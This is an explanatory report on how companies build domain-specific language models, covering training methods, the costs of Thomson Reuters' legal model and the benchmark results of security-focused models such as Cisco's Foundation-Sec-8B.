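# Domain-specific AI models in security, biotechnology and finance, and the risks when companies become model vendors

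## What is a domain-specific language model, and how is one made?

A domain-specific language model is one that a company or research group has trained, or trained further, for a single field, such as law, medicine or computer security. A general model is trained for use across all fields, and the best-known examples come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To make a domain-specific model, companies almost always start from an existing model, called the base model, and train it further on their own data. They usually choose an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Some companies use the resulting model only in-house, while others supply it to customers, partners or even competitors.

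A language model predicts the next word in a text by assigning a probability to every possible word. *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024) gives the example of "Thanks for all the", after which the model assigns a probability to "fish" and to every other word it could produce. The model actually works with tokens, which are short chunks of text that may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It calculates the probabilities from the tokens so far, using many numbers called parameters (or weights), which are adjusted during training. An "8B" model has about eight billion parameters. To write text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again.

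### Three ways to specialise a model

Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. When a user asks a question, software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the best passages along with the question. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) gives the main reason for using retrieval, which is that knowledge held in weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source, whereas anyone can replace a document in a collection. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), companies now use retrieval by default when a model has to answer questions about documents it was not trained on. Retrieval also makes reliability depend on the search step, because the model will accurately quote a wrong passage if the search returns one.

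Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters using a fairly small set of examples of the wanted behaviour, such as a question paired with a good answer or a security alert paired with its correct classification. Continued pretraining also changes them, but with a large body of ordinary text from the field that has no questions or labels attached. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) makes the same distinction, between next-token prediction on text and training on instructions. Some recent work calls continued pretraining "mid-training", especially when the developers have rewritten or carefully selected the text first.

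### The same loss on different data

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the model is, and this number is the loss. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, the next-token loss is

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every position t in the text. At each position the formula takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 0.5, the position adds about 0.7 to the loss; if it was 0.01, the position adds about 4.6. The training software works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the total, moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over billions of tokens.

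The formula is the same for text on any subject. The correct answer at each position is the next token in the text, so a company can train on incident reports or contracts without paying anyone to label them. Continued pretraining therefore uses the same loss as the original pretraining and changes only the data and the starting parameters, which are the trained values instead of random ones. Training on vulnerability reports shifts the parameters until "overflow" becomes a very likely token after "buffer". With enough of these reports, the parameters also encode less obvious patterns, such as which kinds of description go with which class of software weakness. Fine-tuning on written answers often uses the same formula, summed only over the tokens of the answer, with the question as context.

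Tokens need not be words. A transaction model trains on sequences of payments or account events, and a protein model may treat each amino acid as a token. Other molecular models predict a shape or a chemical property and need a different loss. All of these models use pretraining and fine-tuning, and some drug companies add federated learning, in which each party keeps its data and shares only changes to the model. But they are not language models and do not write prose, so evidence about how text models behave does not necessarily apply to them.

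### The usual sequence of training

Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, describes a common method used by firms including Cisco, the software company C3 AI and Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Teams first test several open models on their own work and choose the best as a base. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after testing candidates on coding knowledge and on its own code. C3 AI has repeated its whole process over five generations as stronger open models appeared.

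The next step is filtering, which removes most of what a company has collected. For Cisco's security model, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) report in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* that they gathered over 4 tebibytes of raw material from the web and ended with just under 25 gibibytes of clean text, or 5.1 billion tokens. A simple filter that kept any document containing one of about 800 security terms let through too much irrelevant text, so they trained a small classifier on 26,000 documents that a Google model had labelled as relevant or not. They also removed duplicates and personal information. Ready-made filters for "good English" worked poorly because descriptions of vulnerabilities are full of code and abbreviations, which such filters classify as bad English. A company that uses private archives instead of public text, as Cisco did, faces the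 same steps and must also establish whether it has the right to train on each part.

Some developers go further and rewrite the text. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn a small, expert-vetted set of security documents into paraphrases, textbook chapters and short questions with answers. The same model then graded every sample, and the team discarded those scoring below 8 out of 10. An 8B model trained on this material did better on nearly all their security tests than one trained on about twice as many tokens of raw text. Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that a model checking its own output may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

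Developers then mix in general text, for reasons given in the part on forgetting below, and run the continued pretraining. Once the data is ready, this step can require only modest hardware. Ovadia and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

After this stage, a base model may know a good deal about the field, but it tends to continue the user's text instead of answering. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model on worked examples. *DACP* (2025) describes a model for summarising phone conversations that was fine-tuned on 84,585 examples, covering general instructions and tasks on conversations. GPT-4 wrote the responses, and human reviewers corrected them.

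Many teams then train on preferences. Each question comes with two answers and a judgement of which is better, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a score is given to each, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This works most cleanly where a program can check the result. Ovadia and colleagues used it for tasks such as matching a vulnerability record to its official weakness class, and their security model stayed ahead of the ordinary Qwen3-8B throughout the training. Their preference stage, which used general data, barely changed average security scores (62.4 before and 61.7 after, for the 8B model). The domain knowledge had come from the earlier stages. Cursor runs its reinforcement learning in coding environments that resemble its product, so the model trains with much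 the same harness (the software that gives a model its tools, data and procedure) as it will have in use.

Evaluation has to cover general knowledge as well as the model's field. Cisco's model improved on tests of threat intelligence, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 61.7% to 59.3%. Developers also have to keep test questions out of the training data, which is difficult in security because both often come from the same public databases. Ovadia and colleagues deleted every training sample that shared a run of 13 words with a test, but note that paraphrased test questions could still have remained.

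### Low-rank adaptation

Changing all the parameters of a large model takes a great deal of memory, and it leaves the company with a full-sized copy for every task. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids both costs. Most of a model's parameters sit in large matrices, tables of numbers that multiply the data passing through. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original matrix W and add a trainable correction made of two thin ones:

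W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number the developer picks. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added together. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

LoRA trains two small matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), instead of the full d × k matrix W. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable parameters as r × (d + k), against d × k for the full matrix. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, LoRA trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 parameters, less than 1% of that number. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A company can add BA into W permanently, so the model runs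 no slower than before, or keep one base model and swap small adapters for different tasks or customers.

LoRA can store less new information than full fine-tuning. In the experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), it matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, and in reinforcement learning it did so even at rank 1. It fell behind when the data exceeded what the adapter could hold, as the data normally does in continued pretraining on billions of tokens.

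### Forgetting, and why general text goes back in

Training a model on new data can damage its old abilities because the same parameters serve every subject. If the loss is computed only on legal text, it doesn't measure how well the model handles chemistry or follows instructions. Training therefore makes changes that improve the model's legal predictions even when they weaken those other abilities.

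Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells training tools, measured this in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) with a model meant to serve as an internal assistant. The company trained Qwen3-8B, which could already chat and follow instructions, on its own documents, then tested the model on questions about those documents and on a standard test of instruction-following.

| Training | Company knowledge | Instruction-following |
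|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Company documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat data | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then a repair step | 41% | 83% |

In the repair step, the trained model wrote answers to general prompts and the original model graded them token by token. Mixing in chat data prevented the collapse, but no mixture preserved the original score. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still lost some of its instruction-following ability. The developers of Thomson Reuters' legal model also worried about this weakness. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) cites research identifying instruction-following as the main ability that erodes.

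Losses are sometimes smaller. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found little to moderate forgetting in Qwen models specialised for code and mathematics, with more in mathematics and less in larger models.

The usual defence is replay, which means putting general text back into the mixture so that the loss again includes the old material. How much to add is not settled. The phone-conversation model used 25 billion general tokens and 25 billion from its field. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, compared mixtures of 50 billion tokens for a small mathematics model. With no general text it solved 19.3% of a set of school problems; with 8 billion general tokens it solved 21.0%; with 16 billion, 15.2%. Yet 1.6 billion also did worse than none at all, which is hard to explain and suggests that the exact optimum deserves little weight. (Qi and colleagues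 describe the best share as around 5%, but 8 out of 50 is 16%.)

Replay can even help the model learn the new subject. In experiments on very small models, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that training without replay would have needed up to 1.87 times as much domain data to do equally well. The benefit was greatest when the original pretraining had contained little domain data, and a company's private records are an extreme case of this. However, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that replay does not make up for leaving domain data out of the original pretraining, which a company cannot control when it starts from somebody else's base model.

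### What each method suits

Lorica gives a reasonable rule of thumb, which is to use retrieval for information that changes or is too large to put into weights, fine-tuning for behaviour on particular tasks, and continued pretraining for knowledge that is scarce in public data. Experiments support parts of it, with complications.

Retrieval worked much better than continued pretraining for new facts in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested older 7B models on multiple-choice questions about events of 2024, which were too recent for the models to have learned about. Mistral-7B got 28% right, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. Continued pretraining on articles about the events raised this to 32%, and retrieval raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs raised it to 81%,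 but the pairs had the same format as the test and came from the same collection of articles, so some of the gain came from practice on similar questions. Continued pretraining was also at a disadvantage because it was done with a small LoRA adapter, and LoRA is weakest at this kind of training.

In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) found the opposite in medicine. Buskila tested two 4B models on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The general model scored 46.4% and its medically trained version scored 53.3%, while retrieval made no statistically significant difference to either. One plausible reason is that these questions ask for a diagnosis based on several findings, and no single passage contains the answer. Buskila also notes that models this small may struggle to use retrieved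 passages, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

Retrieval alone worked poorly for C3 AI, whose software relies on a proprietary system of data types that does not appear in public training data. Models using only retrieval passed 11% of the company's internal coding tests, according to Lorica. With agents and tools, leading general models passed around 60%, but each response took about two minutes. Domain training and retrieval also work well together, since a model with domain training can still look up new documents.

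### Who counts as a model vendor

A model vendor is a company that supplies its own model to others, alone or inside a product. The technical work may be the same as at a company that trains a model only for its own use, but people who had no part in the training depend on the result. Cisco, for example, has published the parameters of its security model and is building the model into security products, and Cursor offers its Composer model to the programmers who use its software. Reddit, by contrast, trained a model to help moderate its own site, so the model's mistakes are primarily Reddit's problem.

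Users can inspect and change some models more than others. Anyone who downloads the parameters of Cisco's model can test the model or train it further. Thomson Reuters supplies its model inside a legal product and tells customers that it alone decides how the model is trained, where it runs and how it behaves.

Most of these companies are also downstream modifiers, companies that change someone else's model and then use or supply the result. Cisco, for instance, modified Meta's Llama 3.1. A company can become a vendor without planning to. Thomson Reuters' model began as an internal project and went into a product for customers in August 2026.

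## Why do companies train their own models, and what does it cost?

Thomson, which Thomson Reuters launched in August 2026, is the best-documented example of a company training a large model on its own archive. It covers law and tax, but the company has published enough about its costs and methods to check the usual reasons for training a model against figures.

Thomson Reuters mainly sells software to lawyers, accountants and compliance departments. It also owns the Reuters news agency, but Joel Hron, its chief technology officer, says in The Data Exchange's *Why Build Your Own AI Model When Frontier Models Already Exist?* (2026) that news is less than 10% of the business. Its legal products include Westlaw, a large legal database, and Practical Law, a collection of guidance for lawyers. CoCounsel, its AI assistant for lawyers, runs on models from several suppliers.

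### How Thomson Reuters built the model

According to Lorica, the company first tried commercial models and fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning, a cheaper approach that improved results on the chosen tasks but made other abilities worse.

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) report in *Thomson* that they later returned to LoRA in search of a gentler form of continued pretraining. They also tested shorter training runs and lower learning rates, which make each change to the parameters smaller. All three methods protected the model's general abilities but reduced what it learned about law by a similar amount. After the later training stages, none of the resulting models did better, in law or in general, than a model that had skipped continued pretraining.

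What worked was to train hard and then undo part of the change. This technique, called model merging, takes a weighted average of the parameters before and after continued pretraining:

W_merged = (1 − α) W_before + α W_after

With α = 0.3, for example, the merged model keeps 30% of the change to every parameter. Chen and colleagues tried four learning rates, 20 billion to 200 billion tokens of text, and merges that kept 10% to 100% of the change. Models trained long and aggressively, then merged to keep only a small part of the change, did better on both legal and general tests than models trained gently.

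Thomson Reuters chose Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, as its base model after comparing candidates on its own tests. The larger version of Thomson starts from the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-397B. Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London first changed how this model answers politically contested questions. They compared its internal activity on sensitive and neutral prompts, edited the weights to suppress the difference, and then trained the model to prefer answers that follow a published set of principles. This produced a separate model called Snowdon, to which Thomson Reuters then added legal knowledge.

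The text for that step came from a collection of more than 19 trillion public and proprietary tokens. The team worked with DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, to cut this to 200 billion tokens, about 1%. The final mixture was roughly one third proprietary documents, one third synthetic text rewritten from those documents, and one third general text to limit forgetting. Kardos-Nyheim says the company has so far used less than 10% of its own content.

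Reinforcement learning then taught the model to use the company's search tools. Given a legal question written by an expert, the model searched the company's databases, read what it found and wrote a report with citations. Its score depended partly on whether each cited source existed and supported the claim. During the first stage of this training, the share of claims supported by the cited source rose from about 47% to 65% for the smaller version of Thomson, and the share without any citation fell from 13% to about 1%. The share of claims contradicted by their own sources, a more serious error, hardly changed.

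The finished model scored higher than Qwen on most of the company's tests. The main exception was coding, where its score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%, well behind the leading general models.

### What the $40 million paid for

Chen and colleagues put the cost of the final training run for the larger model at under $450,000. The run lasted about three weeks and used 87,842 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), at just over $5 each. Continued pretraining took about 41% of those hours, the preference training that followed took about 1%, and reinforcement learning took about 57%, including the hours spent running other models to grade the answers.

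The whole project cost about $40 million over two years. The final run was therefore roughly 1% of the total:

$450,000 ÷ $40,000,000 ≈ 1.1%

The rest paid for staff, expert lawyers, outside partners and computing for experiments. Chen and colleagues say that most of the total went to reusable research and infrastructure. Lorica puts the core team at about 30 scientists and engineers. At an assumed $300,000 each per year, used only to show the scale, two years of their work would cost $18 million.

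Experiments are expensive because a team usually has to train a model before it can tell that an approach has failed. The team had to take all the gentler forms of continued pretraining through the later training stages before it could see that none of them had helped. The project used up to 368 processors at once.

The lawyers' work is harder to replace with computing. Kardos-Nyheim says partner-level lawyers worked full-time for months on rubrics, which list everything a correct answer must contain, and other lawyers spent thousands of hours choosing the better of two answers. Experts prepared more than 11,000 questions and other items for 20 internal tests. Their judgements also had to be made consistent, because good lawyers often disagree. Kardos-Nyheim cites a study in which three legal experts marked the same answers out of ten and differed by nearly two points on average. Training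 on such marks without resolving the differences would teach the model a mix of incompatible standards.

Another company could easily spend more than $40 million to get the same result. Thomson Reuters already had the archive, the search products and about 1,500 attorney-editors who write and edit legal content. In 2024 it also bought Safe Sign Technologies, the start-up whose researchers became the core of the team. Chen and colleagues do not list the purchase price among the costs.

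The next version should cost Thomson Reuters much less, since the tests and software now exist. Chen and colleagues say the work took three months, from the first experiments with Qwen3.5-397B to the finished models. A new version will probably cost more than the final run but less than the whole project. This cost will recur, as Kardos-Nyheim says the company has already changed its base model many times and will keep doing so.

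Thomson Reuters can afford the project. In November, it reported third-quarter revenue of $1,833 million (Thomson Reuters, 2026), so the project cost about two days' revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $100 million, the same project would cost almost five months' revenue.

### What the model does in the product

Hron told Lorica that Thomson handles about 5 to 10% of inference (running a trained model to produce answers) in CoCounsel. Claude, models from OpenAI and Google, and some smaller models handle the rest. At the launch, Hron said CoCounsel still relied mostly on Claude, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*.

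Thomson is mainly used for Tabular Analysis, a feature that answers the same questions about every document in a large collection. A law firm might use it to check thousands of contracts before a merger. Gillin (2026) reports in *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* that Thomson is the default model for this feature, but a customer's administrators can choose another.

Other companies also use their own models for part of the work. C3 AI's Narwhal model handles coding, documentation and customer support for C3's software, while customers can run other models on the company's platform. Cursor offers its Composer model alongside models from other suppliers.

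### Do the reasons hold up?

**Cost per query.** Hron named cost as one of the main reasons for building Thomson and compared using other companies' models to renting a house instead of buying one. The argument is strongest for high-volume work. According to Thomson Reuters' *Why we built Thomson*, Tabular Analysis can answer up to 100 questions about each of up to 10,000 documents, for up to a million answers per job. If Thomson saved one cent per answer, a figure invented for illustration, a full-sized job would save $10,000, and recovering $40 million would take 4,000 such jobs. The calculation shows why the company started with this feature rather than occasional questions from individual lawyers.

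However, much of the saving may come from using an open-weight model rather than training it. Thomson has the same architecture as Qwen3.5-397B, so producing a token should cost about the same with either. Thomson Reuters could have run the original Qwen model and paid nothing for training. The $40 million makes financial sense only if the training made the model good enough for work that Qwen could not do well. The company's published comparison of cost and performance also estimates Thomson's running costs from Alibaba's public prices rather than Thomson Reuters' actual bills.

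**Control.** A company that rents a model cannot change its parameters, and the supplier can change the price or withdraw the model. Kardos-Nyheim says Thomson Reuters worried about depending on another company's pricing, and about needing an ability that no supplier planned to develop. Its work on Qwen's political answers is good evidence that owning the parameters gives a company control. On Thomson Reuters' own test of political neutrality, Qwen3.5-397B scored 51.5% and Snowdon scored 85.3%. The final version of the training step that changed these answers used 210 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,100 at the price of the main run.

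The company's control is still incomplete. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no say over the data used to train Qwen and that they still depend on hardware suppliers. The company also depends on someone continuing to release strong open-weight models, and The Next Web reports that Alibaba, which develops Qwen, wants to charge its biggest users.

**Confidentiality.** Law firms have strong reasons to ask where their clients' documents go. Thomson Reuters (2026) says it does not train on customer data without explicit consent, and running its own model means it need not send documents to another AI company. But this benefit covers only the work that model does, and other models handle 90 to 95% of CoCounsel's inference. Confidentiality is also a better reason to host a model than to train one, because a company that runs an unmodified open-weight model on its own servers keeps its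 documents just as private.

One reason companies train their own models is that public data lacks knowledge they need. The clearest example is C3 AI's coding tests, described in the previous section, where agents and tools raised the pass rate from 11% to about 60% but took about two minutes per response.

These figures come from C3 AI, which used its own tests and was explaining why it trains its own models, so they are evidence from one company with a stake in the conclusion. Both pass rates are for general models, and the improvement came from giving those models agents and tools, without any training, so the figures do not show how much C3's own training adds. Two minutes is a long wait for a programmer who wants a suggestion while typing, but it may be acceptable for a job that runs overnight. Training therefore looks most useful where the knowledge is private and the answer has to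 come quickly.

**Bargaining power.** A company with its own model can threaten to move work away from a supplier, though this reason has the least evidence behind it. Hron said that Thomson Reuters isn't necessarily tied to Qwen either, since it can repeat its training on another base model. The threat to commercial suppliers is limited for now, because Thomson does so little of CoCounsel's work, and Thomson Reuters expanded its partnership with Anthropic in May 2026. The company already had some leverage before Thomson existed, because CoCounsel could switch between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

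Thomson Reuters also hopes to sell access to the model. Gillin reports that in August the company was discussing direct access with large law firms and corporations. In November, its chief executive said discussions about "commercial opportunities for Thomson LLM" were continuing.

### Services that make customisation easier

Few companies can assemble a team like Thomson Reuters', and several suppliers now sell parts of the process. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, launched one of the most ambitious services, Nova Forge, in December 2025. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025), customers can start from early checkpoints of Amazon's Nova models, which are copies of the models' parameters saved before training was finished. Customers then mix their own data with data that Amazon has selected, and can train the model by reinforcement learning with their own way of scoring answers.

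Early checkpoints let a company add its data before pretraining ends, which most open-weight models do not allow. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* suggests that this timing matters. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, similarly argues for adding a company's data "at the right time" during training, as quoted in VentureBeat's *With Nova Forge, AWS gives companies a path to build foundation-class models*. AWS, which sells Nova Forge, also says that mixing in Amazon's data will prevent the model from losing basic abilities such as following instructions, but Chen and colleagues needed model merging as well as general text to come close to that.

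Nova Forge costs $100,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). This is 0.25% of what Thomson Reuters spent, but the two figures do not cover the same things. A Nova Forge customer still has to find and clean its data, check that it has the right to use that data, and pay experts to decide what a good answer looks like. It also runs the finished model on AWS, so it gets a more suitable model but still depends on a large supplier.

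Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) reported that early customers included Booking.com and the drug developer Nimbus Therapeutics. Reddit used the service for its moderation model. According to Lorica, Reddit says the model misses fewer threats and does work that previously needed several models. Cursor instead built much of its own training infrastructure.

For companies that prefer open-weight models, the research firm Forrester lists tools from Nvidia, IBM, Together AI and others. It argues that these tools and better open-weight models have made customisation affordable for many more companies. Its recent examples include a model for insurance underwriting from Travelers and models for marketing from Optimizely. It also notes that Databricks and ServiceNow have given up on their more general models. Forrester describes the number of new models as still a "relative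 trickle" and expects it to grow. In a Forrester survey, 18% of decision-makers in financial services said they planned to invest in foundation models (large models that can serve many tasks) within 12 months, though some of those plans will not be carried out.

### Is the model itself an advantage?

Some sceptics accept that customised models are useful but doubt that owning one keeps a company ahead for long. Forrester's *Banks Are Building Private Models, But The Model Is Not The Moat* argues that a model's parameters lose value quickly as better base models appear. Competitors cannot copy a company's record of what its customers did and what happened next, such as which borrowers repaid their loans, and the company can use that record to improve each new model. On this view, most banks should adapt existing models or buy them, because few have enough data and expertise to train their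 own from scratch.

Hron said something similar two months before Thomson's launch. In an interview summarised in 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *Legal AI, Trust, and Agents* (2026), he said the real competitive value lay in trusted content, expert systems, governance and "domain-specific intelligence". The last item could include a model, so he was not necessarily contradicting the decision to build one, but the company had most of the things on the list before Thomson.

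At the launch, Thomson Reuters made the stronger claim that training and human expertise produce improvements that access to the right content does not. Some of its best-known results cannot settle this, because the systems compared differed in both model and content. Hron and Schwarz (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*, describe a test on 53 legal research questions in which Thomson searched Westlaw and Practical Law while its rivals searched the web. Thomson's citations supported 83% of its claims, compared with 65% and 68% for two leading general models. Better databases could explain much of that difference. The same problem affects a larger blind comparison by Chen and colleagues, which covered more than 3,000 conversations. Experts clearly preferred Thomson, with its licensed databases, on legal questions, but the results on general questions were mixed.

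Chen and colleagues also ran more informative tests, in which every model had the same tools. In legal research, Thomson scored 88.9% and the original Qwen model scored 87.3%, so the training added only 1.6 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special legal training from Thomson Reuters, scored 90.8%. On the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, a public test of how well AI agents carry out legal work, the training raised the score much more, from 70.6% to 85.7%. Good content and tools therefore seem to account for most of the performance in legal research, while training can matter a great deal in other legal tasks. Thomson Reuters ran these tests itself, and Gillin noted at the launch that the company's results had received little independent validation.

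Competitors can also train models. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, launched a legal model called Tenet the day before Thomson launched its own. Tenet is based on the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. Having a legal model is therefore not unusual in itself, though the launches are not evidence of which model is better.

Supporters of customisation reasonably answer that even if a model loses value, the company keeps the means of making the next one. Lorica calls this the "model factory", and Chen and colleagues use the same term for their data preparation, tests and training software. Chen and colleagues estimate that their training was equivalent to up to seven months of progress by the leading AI companies, because it started with a base model comparable to the best of November 2025 and produced one that beat several models released as late as June 2026. If progress continues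 at a similar speed, new general models will catch up with any one version of Thomson in about the same time, and the company will have to retrain regularly to keep its lead.

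## How do security companies build models from attack data, and how well do they work?

A security company can train a model on written reports of past attacks. Some companies also have private records of what happened on customers' computers during intrusions. Cisco trained its security model on public text. CrowdStrike, which monitors companies' computers for intruders, says it also trained on its private records. It is hard to judge how much those records help, partly because security work is difficult to test.

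### What the models are meant to do

Monitoring software on laptops, servers and cloud accounts produces telemetry, a record of events such as logins, new programs and network connections. Detection rules, which are short programs, search the telemetry for suspicious patterns and raise an alert when they find one. Analysts then sort the alerts, a job known as triage. A login from an unfamiliar country, for example, may come from an attacker with a stolen password or an employee on a business trip.

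When an alert looks real, an analyst investigates. CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) describes this as reconstructing events across computers, user accounts and cloud systems to find out how far the intruder has got. A slow investigation gives the intruder more time to spread.

Analysts also read reports of attacks on other organisations and match each action to an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The shared labels let a team check which techniques its rules cover, and a detection engineer writes new rules to fill the gaps. A good rule detects behaviour that would recur in another attack, because a rule that detects one internet address stops working as soon as the attacker changes address.

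Language models are well suited to matching reports to techniques, since the input and output are both text. Telemetry is harder because there is far too much of it for a model to read, so the model usually has to write a query, read the results and choose the next query.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company records 1,000,000 events a day and 10 of them belong to attacks. Its detector catches 60% of the attack events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

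- True alerts: 10 × 0.6 = 6
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

About 6 of the 1,006 alerts (0.6%) are real. If we assume each alert takes five minutes to check, the day's alerts take 84 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people.

The detector looks accurate, but attacks are so rare that even a tiny error rate on harmless events swamps the real alerts. If π is the share of events that belong to attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

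share of alerts that are real = πd ÷ (πd + (1 − π)f)

CrowdStrike reports a 29% relative improvement in detection for its new system. An improvement of that size would raise the detection rate, d, from 60% to 77.4%, giving 7.7 true alerts a day instead of 6, with the same 1,000 false ones. The extra one or two could matter a great deal if they exposed an intrusion that would otherwise have been missed, but the analysts' workload would not shrink. Halving the false-positive rate, f, would remove 500 alerts a day. For half of all alerts to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.0006%, or six in a million.

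The example is simplified, since one attack usually produces many events and a detector needs to catch only some of them. But it shows why a higher detection rate means little unless the vendor also gives the false-positive rate.

### Cisco's model and its public training text

Cisco's security model, Foundation-Sec-8B, is the modified Llama 3.1-8B described earlier. Kassianik and colleagues collected its training text with a general web crawler and with custom scrapers for sites they already knew to be good. The hand-picked sources include ATT&CK, official vulnerability databases, incident-handling guides, cloud documentation and textbooks (Cisco, 2026). The team gave extra weight to documents about attackers' tactics. It also dropped most of its simple quality filters after finding that some removed pages from the vulnerability databases and ATT&CK.

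Kassianik and colleagues compared the result with its own base model, with a Llama model almost nine times larger and with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini:

| Test | Llama 3.1-8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1-70B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-intelligence questions | 62.3% | 66.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% |
| Matching vulnerabilities to weakness classes | 63.0% | 72.0% | 70.9% | 65.9% |
| CyberMetric (general security questions) | 84.8% | 84.8% | 91.8% | 88.9% |
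| SecBench (security knowledge and reasoning) | 73.5% | 72.3% | 83.2% | 80.0% |

The training clearly helped Foundation-Sec classify vulnerabilities, but its lead over the larger Llama model on that task is too small to show that it is better, because its score typically varied by 1.7 points from run to run. The training did not improve its results on the two broader security tests, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Google's experimental SecGemini, which combined a version of Gemini with live threat intelligence, scored about 86% on each of the first two tests.

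A later version can hold a conversation. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) describe training it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. They relied on the earlier pretraining for security knowledge and avoided teaching new security facts at this stage, because earlier research had linked new facts in fine-tuning to more invented answers. The finished model follows instructions slightly better than Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1-8B and comes within three points of it in mathematics and coding. Its MMLU score was weaker, which they read as a sign of narrow knowledge.

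Weerawardhena and colleagues also found two problems with the tests that the whole field uses. One public training set, Primus-Reasoning, contained between 75% and 92% of the questions in the vulnerability-classification test, depending on how they searched for matches. Its creators had openly built it from the same tasks, but a developer who trained on it without checking would get a badly inflated score. The tests also cover application security much more than security operations, which includes triage and investigation, so a high average score can be a poor measure of how well a model does an analyst's daily work.

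### Changing what goes into the training data

In 2026 two research teams got larger gains from small models by choosing or rewriting the training text more carefully. For *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to pick out about 90 billion tokens of security text from a public web collection of about 15 trillion. They mixed in general educational text at a 30% ratio to limit forgetting, removed duplicates, and stopped training after 11.7 billion tokens to control the cost. They then added a much smaller set of trusted material, such as security frameworks, expert write-ups and software manuals.

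To create the fine-tuning data, one language model planned which skills each trusted document could be used to teach, and another turned those plans into conversations between a user and an expert. This produced 266,000 conversations from fewer than 29,000 documents.

Most of the improvement on security tests came from the small trusted collection. The base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, averaged 80.8% on nine of these tests. Training on the web text alone raised the average to 82.7%, the trusted material alone raised it to 84.5%, and both together raised it to 84.6%. Adding the 11.7 billion tokens of web text to the trusted material therefore made almost no difference to the average, although it helped on some individual tests. The model's average on general tests fell by 1.6 points before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, which included general examples, RedSage scored well above the ordinary chat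 version of Qwen3-8B on the same general tests.

The choice of base model mattered even more. Qwen3-8B-Base, which had no special security training, averaged four points higher than Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, but Cisco's model was far better at classifying vulnerabilities (75.4% against 63.5%). OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, released in 2025, averaged 86.3%, five points ahead of the best RedSage chat model, though RedSage narrowly beat GPT-5 at classifying vulnerabilities.

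MiST, a model from the Israeli security company Dream, goes further and trains on almost no raw documents. Ovadia and colleagues drew its rewritten training text, described earlier, from vulnerability records, ATT&CK, official guidance and existing detection rules. The 8B version averaged 61.7% on their security tests, up from 48.6% for Qwen3-8B, and the 32B version rose from 54.6% to 63.2%. Both versions kept their general ability, although the 8B version lost 1.5 points on instruction-following.

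The gain was largest in identifying ATT&CK techniques from descriptions of attacks. Qwen3-8B got 9.4% right, the 8B MiST got 57.3%, and GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, got 53.2%. This is good evidence that training can help with one of the jobs analysts do. The comparison may overstate MiST's advantage, because Ovadia and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could.

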